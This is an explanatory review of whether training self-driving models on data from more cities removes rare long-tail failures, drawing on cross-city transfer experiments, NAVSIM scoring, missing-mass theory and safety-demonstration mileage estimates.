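# Does more varied training data solve the long tail? Evidence from self-driving cars in new cities

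## The claim that more varied driving data removes rare failures

A self-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in response to what its sensors detect. Nearly all such systems learn at least part of this from recordings of people driving. They can handle ordinary traffic for long stretches, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a car encounters. Many developers expect that recordings from more places will remove most long-tail failures.

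*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tests how a system trained only on driving in Boston performs in Singapore. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so the system now meets oncoming cars on its right, and a right turn crosses their path, which it does not in Boston. Recordings from Singapore would very likely help, and so might recordings from London or Tokyo, where traffic also keeps left. It is much less clear whether any of these recordings would help the system respond to a police officer waving traffic through a red light, because this happens only now and then in all of these cities and recordings from any one of them will seldom contain it.

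Left-hand traffic is a *local difference*, something common in one place and absent or uncommon in another. The officer is a *globally rare event*, something that seldom happens in any city. A local difference causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. A globally rare event can cause problems without such a shift. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that such an event can belong to the distribution the developers set out to sample and still be too rare to appear in the sample.

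### Two ways to build a driving system

The older design is modular. One component detects objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will go, and others plan a path and turn it into steering and braking. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, note that engineers most often write the planner as a set of rules, and that these rules often cannot handle the vast number of situations on the road. Many modular systems also depend on a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs and signals that the operator prepares before its cars start work in a city.

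An *end-to-end model* is one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path. End-to-end and modular systems overlap, since modular systems also use neural networks for detection, and several end-to-end models keep intermediate outputs such as a list of nearby vehicles. They differ more in training. Developers adjust all parts of an end-to-end model together to improve the final plan. In a modular system, the detector and the planner have separate targets, and errors can accumulate from one to the next.

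Most end-to-end models learn by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, each training example pairs the sensor readings *s* at one moment with the action *a* that the human driver took, which is usually the path of the car over the next few seconds. The network, whose adjustable parameters go by the symbol θ, produces a path of its own, π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*). A loss function ℓ measures how far the two paths lie apart, and training changes θ in small steps to bring down the average loss over the recordings *D*:

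$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\right]$$

The average error that training reduces covers only the recorded driving. If one example in a million shows a motorcyclist lying in the lane, such scenes carry about a millionth of the weight, and training can leave the car's response to them wrong while barely raising the average. If no example shows one, the response depends entirely on what the network carries over from other scenes. It may carry over a good deal, and much of the disagreement about varied data is about how much.

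Chen and colleagues discuss two further weaknesses of imitation. The first is covariate shift, a special case of distribution shift. The recordings show only where competent drivers went, so a model that drifts slightly off their line reaches positions that no recorded driver occupied, and its errors then compound. The second is causal confusion, in which a network relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses the behaviour of surrounding cars to decide whether to stop or go. This shortcut works well on average but doesn't help a car that arrives first at the junction.

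Modular systems have this problem too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A good map would give a modular system the lane directions in Singapore, so it could avoid the most obvious trouble in the Boston example, but someone would have to survey every new city. A map can't show what a police officer will do, and the system has a rule for that only if an engineer thought to write one.

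### Datasets and tests

Researchers often use four public sources of driving data. nuScenes contains 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range finder). nuPlan is a larger collection from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with a simulator for testing planners. NAVSIM is a benchmark that uses about 120 hours of nuPlan data. Argoverse 2 comes from six US cities (Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C.) and is widely used to predict how other road users will move.

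None of these is a sample of the long tail. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, reports that about three quarters of the scenarios in nuScenes are simple straight driving. The NAVSIM benchmark therefore leaves out scenes that a car could pass by holding its speed and heading, along with scenes where the human driver's own path scored badly, which often pointed to faulty labels. This left about 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples. The remaining scenes were harder, and the score of a baseline that holds its speed and heading fell from 79 to 22 out of 100. However, the filter mostly selects turns and other manoeuvres, which are harder than cruising but not rare.

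Researchers usually split driving data by recording, so the test set can contain other drives down the same streets as the training set. In a *geographically disjoint split*, no test location appears in the training set. This lets researchers measure *zero-shot transfer*, the use of a model without further training in a place from which it had no training data. The *transfer gap* is how much worse a model performs in an unseen place than in one seen in training. For nuScenes, Naeinian and colleagues express it as the error in the new city divided by the error in the training city, so 1 means no loss. This ratio also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two cities, which is a reason to measure transfer in both directions.

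An *open-loop test* compares the planned path with a recording of a human driver, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. The usual measure is displacement error, the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions. It takes little compute but can mislead, because it penalises a safe path that differs from the one the human took. In a *closed-loop test*, run in simulation or on the road, the system's actions change what it encounters next, so a small mistake can grow into a large one.

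NAVSIM lies between the two. The model receives the sensor data once and plans a four-second path that it cannot revise. A simulator then drives the car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. Naeinian and colleagues call this closed-loop evaluation, but *S2Planner* (2026) rightly stresses that it does not measure driving among road users who react.

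The benchmark's score, PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{PDMS} = 100 \times NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. *NC* (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. *DAC* (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. *EP* (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along the route as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover. *TTC* (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to hitting another vehicle. *C* (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

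Suppose a car makes 80% of the reference progress and gets full marks on every other term. The fraction is (4 + 5 + 2)/12, and the score is 91.7. If the car clips the pavement on the same path, *DAC* is 0 and so is the whole score. An at-fault collision with a road user also makes the score 0, because it sets *NC* to 0. The evaluator scores each scene and then averages, so nine scenes at 91.7 and one in which the car leaves the road give 82.5.

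The same arithmetic makes rare failures hard to see in the score. In a test set of 12,000 scenes, one complete failure lowers the average by less than 0.01 points. PDMS also has no term for driving on the wrong side of the road, which matters for Boston and Singapore. A car that strays into the oncoming lane in NAVSIM loses points only if it collides, nearly collides or loses progress. *ReactDrive* (2026), a paper on simulating driving scenes, reports compliance with the driving direction as a separate figure. NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score with additional rule-compliance terms, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes.

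### The claim as four premises

*Geographic diversity* is the number and variety of distinct places in a training set, as opposed to its total hours. The expectation that more of it will remove rare failures rests on a chain of four premises:

1. Failures in new cities come from situations missing from the training data.
2. Data from more places supplies those situations.
3. Gains on average performance carry over to rare situations.
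4. The gains come fast enough to reach an acceptable failure rate.

Premise 1 is easy to make true by definition. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in or absent from the training data, and adds that any mistake a self-driving car makes without an equipment fault must then involve an edge case. That definition suits a safety engineer, who wants no failure excused as bad luck. But testing the premise as a claim about the world requires an independent way to tell whether the situation was missing from the data or the model failed at something its data contained.

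Premise 2 is most plausible for local differences. Adding data from a country that drives on the left, for example, gives the system plenty of examples of left-hand traffic. For events that are rare everywhere, a new city mainly adds more driving hours in which one might occur, and more hours in the old city would do the same. A system could therefore pass every test of transfer between cities and still fail at events that are rare in all of them.

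Premise 3 links average performance, which researchers mostly measure, to the rare failures that decide safety. The training objective and PDMS both weight situations by how often they occur, so they give rare ones little weight. The average can therefore improve for years because lane changes get smoother, even if rare failures persist.

Premise 4 concerns pace. In many areas of machine learning, error follows a *power law with a floor*: it falls by a fixed power of the amount of data, towards a level that more data cannot lower. With *n* for the amount of data, the curve is

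$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

where *c* is the floor and *b* sets the speed. If *b* is 0.5, four times the data halves the part of the error above the floor. If *b* is 0.1, the same halving takes about a thousand times the data. A developer can thus be right that every additional city helps and still never collect enough of them.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Wayve, a British company that licenses an end-to-end model to carmakers, makes the case for geographic diversity most directly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the volume of data is enormous, "but it's the diversity that's really key". When it announced new funding in February 2026, Wayve (2026) credited data from over 70 countries for its model's ability to drive in more than 500 cities "zero-shot". The company uses that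 term loosely, to mean that it did no fine-tuning specific to a city, even if the training data included some driving there.

Kendall rejects the literal form of premise 2. He tells his interviewers that no training set will ever contain every experience, and that a model with unlimited data would amount to a lookup table, which is neither economically nor technically feasible. On safety, he says that "we can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He hopes that a model trained on varied data will learn something general about driving and apply it to scenes that weren't in its training data. This position is more reasonable than the literal premise, but it makes the argument depend mostly on premise 3.

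Tesla's version of the claim emphasizes quantity. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). The news site Electrek noted that Musk had earlier put the figure at 6 billion. A mileage target doesn't specify where cars should drive, although a large customer fleet will gather more varied data as it covers more distance. In *Cybercab Scale-up* (2026), the roboticist Chris Paxton interprets Tesla's strategy as a bet that end-to-end learning will let it open robotaxi services in more cities, and sooner, than its rival Waymo.

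Koopman thinks the industry has spent tens of billions of dollars learning that "there are too many edge cases to catch them all". Part of the reason is that any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but such ordinary things can combine in a practically unlimited number of ways. A person with one hand on a signpost is a pedestrian who may want to cross, whereas a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a road worker, and the car must wait until the sign turns. Koopman allows that developers might catch enough cases for the public to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, and expects human remote assistants to handle the cases the cars can't until then.

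Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work at Mobileye, which sells driving systems and has a product strategy to defend. They accept that scaling up data is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. They object to premises 3 and 4, arguing that a failure that recurs every time a rare scene appears barely affects average loss, and that error falls too slowly with more data of the same kind. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, are also concerned about diminishing returns and want developers to choose scenes for their value to the model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua disagree with Koopman, however, about the size of the tail. They call it huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it", and they would search for specific failures instead of waiting for them to appear in data from more cities.

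## Local differences and events that are rare everywhere

Left-hand traffic and the officer at a red light are clear cases, but much of the long tail is harder to sort. A practical test is to hold total mileage fixed and change only where the cars drive. A situation is a local difference if the number of recorded examples depends heavily on which cities are chosen, and it is rare everywhere if that number is low and stays about the same. Many situations fall in between, because their frequency varies from city to city without dropping to zero.

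### Four hard cases

Snow is mostly a local difference, since a fleet in Minneapolis records plenty every winter and a fleet in Miami records none. But the season matters as much as the city, because Minneapolis has no snow in July. Koopman describes a similar gap in a data set that covers dry days and rainy days but not roads still damp after rain. Recording more hours in the same city, at other times, would fill that gap.

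School-bus laws are also local. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its stop sign extended, though the details differ between states. American fleets encounter these buses on any school morning, but fleets in most other countries never do. Developers can also write the rule into the software without any examples, but the car still has to recognise when it applies. Koopman notes that a stop sign has no force when it is folded back against the bus, or when a crossing guard holds it loosely at their side. Children rarely run out from behind a school bus even where the buses are common, so one scene can combine a local difference with a globally rare event.

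Flooded roads are harder to classify as either a local difference or an event that is rare everywhere. Some towns have low river crossings that flood every year, so the choice of city matters. Even there, most drivers turn back or find the road closed, so few recordings show deep water up close. A reader who commented on Koopman's essay suggested that milder cases could help, because for every robotaxi stuck in a flood, several others had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. A developer who looked for those drives would have some warning.

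A fallen power line is a nearly pure example of an event that is rare everywhere. Storms bring lines down in almost every region, yet most drivers never encounter one. Lines also tend to fall in clusters, with dozens down in one night and then none for years. A fleet driving in an ice storm may record 30 examples that share the same darkness and ice, which are much less useful than 30 examples from separate occasions.

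### The same miles in one city or in ten

Suppose a developer can afford 10 million miles of recording and has ten cities to choose from. Event A happens once per million miles in every city. Event B happens 100 times per million miles in one of the ten cities and never in the others, and the developer doesn't know which one.

Ten million miles yield about 10 examples of event A however the developer divides them among the cities, but the division matters a great deal for event B. If the developer drives all the miles in one city chosen at random, there is a 90% chance of getting no examples of B and a 10% chance of getting about 1,000. Driving a million miles in each city yields about 100 examples every time. Both plans average 100 examples, but spreading the miles removes the risk of missing B entirely. This is well worth doing because a model usually learns more from its first 100 examples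 of something than from the next 900.

The example favors geographic diversity because the developer can cover every city on the list. If B happened in only one city out of a thousand, a random choice of ten cities would miss it 99% of the time. Some local customs are probably like this. The local customs Koopman lists include parking chairs, which residents leave in the street to reserve a space, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a turn across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. Local differences can therefore have a long tail too, and premise 2 (that data from more places supplies the missing situations) holds best for differences that many cities share.

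Geographic diversity may still help with event A, because a network may learn more from ten examples in ten cities than from ten in one. Suppose A is the officer waving traffic through a red light. Ten recordings from one city are likely to show the same uniform and similar junctions, and a network could learn to react to the colour of the jacket. This is the causal confusion that Chen and colleagues describe. Variety is a natural remedy, because across ten cities the jackets and junctions change while the gesture stays roughly constant, which makes the gesture the more reliable cue. The benefit is smaller if the gestures themselves differ between countries, because the developer then has ten signals with one example of each. Experiments are needed to measure how large the benefit is in practice.

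### The share of situations still unseen

Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. Sort everything a car can meet into types, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that a randomly drawn situation is of type *i*. After *n* independent draws, the chance that type *i* has not come up is (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that the next situation is of a type not yet seen is therefore

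$$U(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study this sum, usually called the expected missing mass. It always shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but they prove that without some assumption about the frequencies, the decline can be slower than any given rate.

Everything then depends on how the frequencies fall off. If there are only *m* types, all equally common, the unseen share is roughly *e*<sup>−n/m</sup> and soon becomes negligible. If the frequencies follow a power law, so that the type of rank *r* has a frequency proportional to *r*<sup>−a</sup> with *a* above 1, the decline is much slower. After *n* samples a learner has typically seen the types with frequencies above about 1/*n*, which are those up to rank *n*<sup>1/a</sup>. The types beyond that rank have a combined frequency of about

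$$U(n)\propto n^{-(1-1/a)}$$

With *a* = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so doubling the data removes 29% of the unseen share, and cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the data. With *a* = 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so doubling the data removes about 13%, and cutting the share tenfold takes about 100,000 times the data. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same exponents for the error of a learner that memorises the right answer for each type it has seen and fails on every other type.

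Training a real network can be slower still. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse a small network that spends 90% of its training on ordinary scenes with two equally correct answers. Each recording shows only one of those answers, so ordinary scenes keep pushing the parameters in random directions. After *T* training steps, the useful signal from a rare scene of frequency *p* is about *pT*, while the accumulated noise is about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The signal stands out only once *T* reaches about 1/(*dp*<sup>2</sup>). A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times the training instead of ten times, which halves both exponents.

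| Tail exponent *a* | Kind of learner | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Memorises, no noise | 29% | 100 times |
| 2 | Trains with noise | 16% | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | Memorises, no noise | 13% | 100,000 times |
| 1.25 | Trains with noise | 7% | 10 billion times |

The noisy rows come from an analysis of a network with one hidden layer, trained on a fresh example at every step. A developer who has recorded a rare scene can show it to the network more often, but the analysis doesn't account for this. Still, the mechanism is plausible, since driving often allows more than one safe choice.

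The largest omission in the memorising model works in the other direction: a learner can generalise to types it never saw, so the unseen share is not the same as the failure rate. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) examines how much this helps. The study used artificial data generated from a grammar, in which rules combine small patterns into larger ones. Some of the rules were made rare according to a power law. A network that learns the rules can handle combinations that were not in its training data.

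The results differed by task. When the network had to name the overall category of an example, it went through a long initial phase, whose length depended on the structure of the data, before its error fell with the same exponent as the memorising learner's. It still had to learn each rare rule from examples. When the network had to predict the next symbol in a sequence, the overall exponent depended on the structure of the data, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details of the curve. So generalisation sometimes removes the penalty of a heavy tail. By analogy, it should help most when familiar parts appear in a new arrangement, such as a person holding a stop sign. A network that has never seen a live cable on the road may have no parts to recombine.

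A developer can estimate the unseen share without knowing *a* by using the Good–Turing estimate, which is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of samples. If a log of 100,000 unusual situations contains 2,000 types that appear only once, about 2% of future unusual situations will be of a new type. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the estimate converges on the true share when frequencies follow a power law. The method requires a consistent rule for what counts as the same type, and independent draws from the distribution of interest. A log from Boston can give a sound estimate of what is still unseen in Boston, but it contains no evidence that Singapore drives on the left. The estimate therefore suits globally rare events much better than local differences in cities the fleet hasn't entered.

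### Koopman's heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman (2018) made an argument about rare events by comparing two imaginary cases in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk that predates most of the end-to-end systems now on the road. In both cases, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every problem that appears.

In the first case there are 100 types of surprise, each of which occurs once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals every type about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second case there are 100,000 types, each of which occurs once per 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

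Koopman calls this limit on testing the heavy tail ceiling. His blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars acceptably safe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) extends the point to a more methodical approach, in which engineers catalogue situations that trigger failures. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost more than any company can afford.

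The numbers are illustrative, and one slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The overall failure rate can't show which case is real because it starts out the same in both, but the cases differ in how often the same type of surprise repeats. After 100 million miles, each car would have met about 100 surprises. In the first case, roughly 37 of those would be of a type seen only once, and in the second, nearly all would be. A company with a careful incident log could therefore use the Good–Turing method to test Koopman's hypothesis well before a billion miles.

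A second reply is that one fix may cover many types of rare event. Koopman partly agrees, and writes in his post that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. In his later essay, he gives the example of seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something seemed off. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman could not see. A driver does not need prior experience of cable leashes to slow down for a strange scene, and slowing down would also be right for thousands of other surprises.

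That response requires the car to notice that a scene is strange. Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in these situations. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method for a driving agent to estimate when its competence is too low, ask for guidance and learn from the episode. The method reduced safety violations across tests that included simulated driving, scenarios from Waymo's logs and a real mobile robot. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works on public roads, where the agent would have to recognise surprises that no test designer had thought of.

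### Liu and Feng's curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that whether the tail is heavy makes no essential difference. They think the problem is that safety-critical events are rare and driving scenes have an enormous number of variables. If they are right, even the first of Koopman's two cases is hard, because each of the 100 surprises occurs only once per 100 million miles and nearly all the training data is about other things.

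They support this with a theorem about training. At each step, training estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of *n* scenes. Let a share ρ of all scenes be safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that the normal scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average, though they still add random noise. They also assume that individual gradients are about as large in normal scenes as in critical ones. Write μ̃ for the estimate from all scenes and μ̂ for one that sets the contribution of normal scenes to zero. Then

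$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$$

If one scene in a million is critical, the variance of the ordinary estimate is higher by a factor of at least a million. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in the rarity of the events, but they define rarity as the negative base-10 logarithm of ρ. The factor is therefore proportional to 1/ρ, so it is ten times larger when events are ten times rarer.

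The theorem supports the conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. A network that imitates human drivers learns a great deal from ordinary scenes early in training, so the assumption that these scenes contribute nothing fits best near the end. Liu and Feng say the assumption about the size of gradients fits best at the beginning. They reasonably add that neither assumption has to hold exactly, but the factor of a million depends on both. The theorem also compares two ways of using the same batch. Setting normal scenes to zero removes noise but adds no critical events, so it doesn't replace the search for examples.

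They also make two points that don't depend on the theorem. Existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1, but the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to 1. And as a car gets safer, it has fewer critical events to learn from, so each improvement makes the next one harder.

Liu and Feng propose three remedies, none of which is driving in more cities. The first is to train on more data about rare events, whether recorded or generated. In an earlier preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that data on crashes alone is not enough, because the network also needs examples of cars narrowly avoiding them. Later work on generated scenarios partly supports this remedy. *RCG* (2025) used records of real accidents to make simulated opponents more realistic, and cars trained against them succeeded 9.2% more often on average. *Collision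 Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), which works backwards from a collision to the events before it, also reports safer driving after training. However, the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cautions that a generator can produce implausible dangers, in which case gains on synthetic scenes may not reduce risk on the road.

The second remedy is to reason about rare events from normal ones. People typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, with few or no crashes, so it must be possible in principle to handle danger without thousands of examples of it. They do start with many years of experience with moving objects and other people, but Liu and Feng suggest that models pretrained on large amounts of language and images could supply something similar. This remedy is in tension with a theorem in which normal scenes contribute nothing,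 and it is close to what Wayve's Kendall hopes varied data will achieve. The third remedy is to make critical events less frequent, for example with defensive driving or roadside sensors that see around corners.

### Kalra and Paddock on demonstrating safety

Even if more data did remove the rare failures, a developer would have trouble showing it. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car fails with probability *F* on each mile, the chance of *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)<sup>n</sup>. To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the fleet must therefore drive without failure for

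$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

miles. At 95% confidence this is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That figure assumes perfect performance. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, the same 100 cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to show that they were safer with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and need other evidence, such as simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. Those methods can miss rare events because, as Koopman notes of simulators and closed tracks, they test only what someone has thought of.

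Bishop (2016) suggested on a system safety mailing list that tests count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are more frequent, because seat belts and air bags will go on preventing most of them from becoming fatal. By his reading of the RAND graph, about a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's figures are 1.6 million miles if there are no reported crashes, and 65 million to show a 20% improvement if there are. Counting crashes makes the test practical but assumes that crashes predict deaths in the same way for software as for people. A car that avoids most minor collisions and drives at full speed into a rare hazard would pass a test that counts crashes but might fail one that counts deaths. Counting crashes therefore relies on premise 3, that average gains carry over to rare situations.

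Fleet size also makes a large difference. Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and argued that widespread deployment would be the true test. Robotaxi fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, so the long waiting times no longer apply. But the required mileage has not changed, and the public shares the risk while the fleets drive those miles.

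Another objection is that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another message to the mailing list, instead considers how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. This is more realistic, but the message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence. It also mentions later work on what happens to such a claim when the car or its use changes. Moving to a new city changes the car's use, so miles driven in the old cities count in full only if the new city has no local differences that matter.

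## How much performance drops in an unseen city

Researchers can train a model in one city and test it in another to check part of premise 1, that failures in new cities come from situations missing from the training data. A large drop in performance would fit the premise but not prove it, because two cities differ in many ways at once.

### Boston to Singapore and back

Naeinian and colleagues tested different *backbones* in an end-to-end planner called LAW, keeping its other parts and the training procedure the same. The backbone turns camera images into features that the rest of the network uses. The standard one, a Swin Transformer, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The alternatives were self-supervised, meaning they were trained on images without labels. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image, I-JEPA learns to predict an abstract description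 of them, and DINOv2 learns to describe different views of one image in the same way. Some versions were trained on general photographs and others on nuScenes. While training the planner, the team either froze the backbone or let it keep changing.

In the nuScenes experiments, planners were trained on either 2.1 hours of driving from Boston or 1.7 hours from Singapore, then tested open-loop in both cities. In the first version of the study, from March 2026, the Boston planner with the supervised backbone had an average path error of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m in Singapore, 9.77 times as large. Its collision rate, the share of planned paths that run into another road user, rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. Performance dropped much less in the other direction. The Singapore planner's error rose from 0.87 m in Singapore to 1.11 m in Boston, a factor of 1.28, and its collision rate rose from 0.58% to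 0.62%.

The results table gives a collision ratio of 19.34 for the move from Boston to Singapore, which matches the rates above. The abstract gives 19.43, apparently by mistake. Naeinian and colleagues later removed all the ratios from the abstract, along with the claim that moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic is especially hard.

These ratios also depend on how hard each city is, so a fairer comparison keeps the test city fixed and changes the training city. In Singapore, a model trained in Boston has 6.7 times the error of one trained locally (5.86 m against 0.87 m). In Boston, a model trained in Singapore has 1.9 times the error of one trained locally (1.11 m against 0.60 m). The asymmetry remains, but it is less extreme than with the earlier ratios of 9.77 and 1.28.

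### Low ratios from poor models

The best-looking result in the March version came from a frozen I-JEPA backbone that had learned from nuScenes images, but the planner worked well only after training in Boston, so it has not solved the transfer problem. After training in Boston, its error in Singapore was 0.95 m, or 1.20 times its error in Boston, and its collision rate fell. When the same design was trained and tested in Singapore, its error was 2.50 m in the main results and 4.52 m in the supplement, compared with 0.87 m for the supervised backbone. When it was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, its error was 3.50 m.

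A model can get a nearly perfect ratio by performing badly in both cities. The DINOv2 backbone that was pretrained on general photographs and fine-tuned in Singapore had an error of 3.69 m there and 3.80 m in Boston, a ratio of 1.03. Three other backbones trained in Singapore, including two that started from random parameters, also had errors between 3.79 m and 3.81 m in Boston. Such close agreement suggests that training failed and that all four networks learned to predict much the same uninformative path.

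A more basic problem is that some Boston and Singapore results in the supplement are identical. One I-JEPA model trained in Boston has errors of 2.42, 4.04 and 5.68 m at one, two and three seconds in both the Boston and Singapore tests, and its collision rates match too. Two different test sets are unlikely to give the same errors to the second decimal at every point, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Several other self-supervised models have the same duplication. The supervised results don't, so they are safer to use.

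Which direction was harder depended on whether the backbone was frozen. With the large I-JEPA backbone frozen, the error was 5.87 m for a model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, and 0.78 m the other way. When the team also trained the backbone, the errors were 3.61 m and 5.60 m, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much a different random start would have changed it.

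### The same transfer with other planners

Other groups have tested the same two cities and found much smaller losses. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes. Its error was 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The collision rate rose from 0.01% in Boston to 0.10% in one Singapore district and 0.51% in another. The 0.51% rate is 51 times the Boston rate, but the Boston test set has only about 3,000 samples, so 0.01% amounts to about one collision, and one more would have halved the ratio.

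*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested small versions of two planners, SparseDrive and VAD, in both directions. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CityTransfer-Bench, which splits nuScenes by city for training in Singapore and testing in Boston, and used it on the UniAD planner.

| Planner | Study | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW, supervised backbone | Naeinian and colleagues | 5.86 m | 1.11 m |
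| SparseDrive | Fang and colleagues | 1.06–1.32 m | not tested |
| SparseDrive, small | Yasarla and colleagues | 0.90 m | 1.01 m |
| VAD, small | Yasarla and colleagues | 1.25 m | 1.16 m |
| UniAD | Qian and colleagues | not tested | 1.05 m |

The 5.86 m error is the outlier. Scoring rules differ somewhat between studies, so small differences between rows are meaningless, but scoring is unlikely to explain a factor of five. SparseDrive also receives the car's current speed as an input, which helps in any city, but VAD doesn't in these tests and its error is still only 1.25 m. The harder direction differs between the two planners that Yasarla and colleagues tested, and neither shows much asymmetry. An error increase of perhaps 0.3 to 0.7 m is therefore a better guess for this pair of cities than a tenfold increase.

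### Four cities in NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues also trained TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, on each of the four NAVSIM cities. The scores below are PDMS for the version with a supervised backbone.

| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
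| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Each column compares models in the same test city. In Las Vegas and Boston, the locally trained model scores clearly higher than the others. In Pittsburgh, the local model does slightly worse than the models from Las Vegas and Boston, and in Singapore it has the lowest score. With Latent TransFuser, a version without lidar, the local model leads in both Pittsburgh and Singapore, but by less than a point. These two cities have the least training data, so a few hours of local data were about as useful as more hours from elsewhere.

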